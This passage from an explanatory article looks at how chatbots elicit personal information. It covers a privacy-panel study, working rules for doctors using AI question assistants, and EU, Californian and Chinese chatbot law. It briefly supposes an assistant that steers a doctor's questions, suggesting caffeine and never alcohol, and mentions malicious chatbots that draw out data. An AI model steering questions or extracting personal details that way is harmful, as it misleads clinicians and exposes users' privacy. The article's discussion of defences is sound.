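The researchers measured attitudes to policies, but not what people revealed about themselves. The equivalent notice at the clinic might read "This chatbot will ask about your drinking so that your doctor can treat you safely." It could put the patient on guard and give her time to settle on "six". But it could also show her why the question matters, and Zhan and colleagues' participants objected most to questions that seemed unrelated to the help they wanted. Part of the reaction in the experiment may also have come from an instruction to hide the chatbot's goal, and the clinic's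 notice would contain nothing as alarming.

### Catching personal details before they leave

Another approach checks the user's message before sending it, without changing the chatbot. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a panel that opened when someone tried to send certain personal details, such as a name, a home address or a US Social Security number. The panel offered to remove each detail or replace it with a fake one. It could also make addresses and dates of birth less specific, for example by keeping only the birth year.

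Ten computer science students used the interface for tasks such as searching a lease and drafting emails. The researchers supplied the documents, which contained personal details, and didn't mention privacy until the end. Every student worked first without the panel, then with it a few days later.

Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of considering privacy and shared most of the sensitive details in the documents. One withheld a few details at first but later stopped, and the tenth barely used the chatbot. In the second session, three of the nine who used the chatbot substantially anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it and one sent it all unchanged. Four students also began removing details by hand before sending a message.

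The panel clearly made anonymising easier, but it always came second, so practice or guessing the study's purpose could explain part of the change. Most of the details also belonged to other people or to an invented scenario. One student was more careful with details presented as her own than with other people's, while another said he didn't mind sharing his own.

The students mostly decided what to protect by asking whether the chatbot needed a detail for the task. They also considered how sensitive the detail was and how much work protecting it would take. Protection sometimes made the chatbot less useful. For example, the panel replaced every name in a message with the same fake one, so the chatbot could no longer tell people apart. One student avoided fake names because he would have had to change them back in the reply.

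More worryingly, protections can give people a false sense of security. The researchers deliberately made the panel ignore health and financial details to see whether students would protect these themselves. Only one student looked for details the panel had missed. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected there might be more, but did nothing. Another student stopped anonymising anything after opting out of having his data used for training and turning off the chatbot's memory.

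Hadi Nezhad and colleagues also describe Casper, which automatically replaces identifying details with placeholders and warns about sensitive topics, and CLEAR, which summarises the relevant privacy policies and explains what could go wrong. A warning about sensitive topics might stop someone from oversharing, but it might also make a patient delete a fact her doctor needs.

Filters of this kind suit a patient at home who asks a general chatbot about her drinking, because she can type "ten drinks a week" without giving her name. Simulations by Wang and colleagues suggest that software may still infer some of what she left out. The filters are much less useful at the clinic, which needs to know both who she is and how much she drinks.

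### Working rules for people who ask questions

None of these remedies protects a doctor from an assistant that keeps suggesting caffeine and never mentions alcohol. Four working rules might help, although none of the experiments discussed here tested them as a defence against question steering. Some did test related measures.

| Working rule | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write your own questions before seeing the AI's | Tested on decisions: measures that make people think for themselves can reduce over-reliance on AI advice | Preparation time |
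| Log the AI's suggestions, including rejected ones | No direct test in the experiments discussed here | More records to store and protect |
| Ask open questions before specific ones | Partly tested on witnesses: misleading questions created false memories, while neutral early questions improved recall | Longer answers, which may miss the point |
| Check important answers by another route | Partly tested on students: those who saw the correct answers learned to distrust a bad assistant | Money, delay and sometimes trust |

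The evidence for the first rule comes from research on "cognitive forcing functions", which Akbulut and colleagues cite in their 2024 paper. These features push people to reason independently, and can be as simple as a delay before the AI's advice appears. Writing questions first does something similar, but it only helps if the doctor asks them. She should therefore ask everything on her own list before turning to the assistant's suggestions, so that she doesn't, for example, replace a question about alcohol with one about caffeine halfway through the appointment.

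Logging the assistant's suggestions makes omissions easier to see. In a single appointment, the doctor can't tell whether the assistant left out alcohol for a good reason, but if alcohol never appears in the suggestions for 200 patients with poor sleep, the pattern is obvious. The log also needs to include what the doctor typed and when, because otherwise nobody can tell whether she or the assistant first brought up stress.

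Open questions should come first because the effect of a specific one is hard to undo. Once the doctor has asked about wine with dinner, she can't know whether the patient would have mentioned it unprompted. But Su and colleagues' interviews showed that open questions may never lead to the subject, so a direct one still has to follow.

Checking works only if the second source makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a model and a reference work are each wrong about 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong about the same question only about 1% of the time. Asking the same model again could leave the figure close to 10%, because the model may repeat its error. A patient may well likewise repeat to the doctor what she told the chatbot, so a blood test would be a better check. But testing her without explaining why could make her trust the clinic less.

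### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. A law that came into force in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026).

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duty in detail. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice and AI companions. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks. A mention in the terms and conditions doesn't count as disclosure, nor does calling the chatbot an "assistant".

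Providers need not give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they were dealing with an AI. The law also exempts systems that it authorises for investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. A police chatbot that questions suspects might therefore not have to disclose that it is an AI.

Article 50 does little to limit how chatbots draw out personal information, because it requires them to tell users that they are AI but not what they are trying to find out. EU data-protection law requires organisations to tell people why they are collecting their data, but they can do so in a privacy policy that few people read, and criminals running malicious chatbots will ignore both laws.

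A separate rule in Article 50 requires organisations that use emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them, with another exception for criminal investigations. This rule might cover an interviewer that looks for signs of stress.

Question steering mostly falls outside the duty to identify a chatbot. When customer-service staff use AI tools to help them communicate, the Commission doesn't count that as direct interaction. By the same reasoning, this rule wouldn't require a doctor to tell a patient that an AI assistant is suggesting questions. The Act separately requires organisations to inform people about certain high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about them, which may cover some medical tools.

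As passed in 2025, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a clear notice when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. It also requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither duty limits the personal questions a chatbot may ask. *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence") (Xin Yanyan, 2026) compares the laws in California and New York with a draft of China's rules. In Xin's account, the American approach leaves users to decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI, and the law intervenes only to prevent extreme harms such as suicide.

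China's rules go further. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to the City-Yuwa law firm's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that companies must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. They must also give users full control over their personal data and prevent its misuse. These last two duties affect disclosure most directly, because they limit what a company can do with what users have told its chatbot.

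The rules exclude task-focused systems such as customer-service and workplace tools, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* (2026). They would probably also exclude a chatbot that only takes a medical history, but they might cover one that also offered patients continuing emotional support.

Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that China's two largest AI platforms shut down their customised personas on the day the rules took effect. The millions of users who had built relationships with these personas had ten days' notice.
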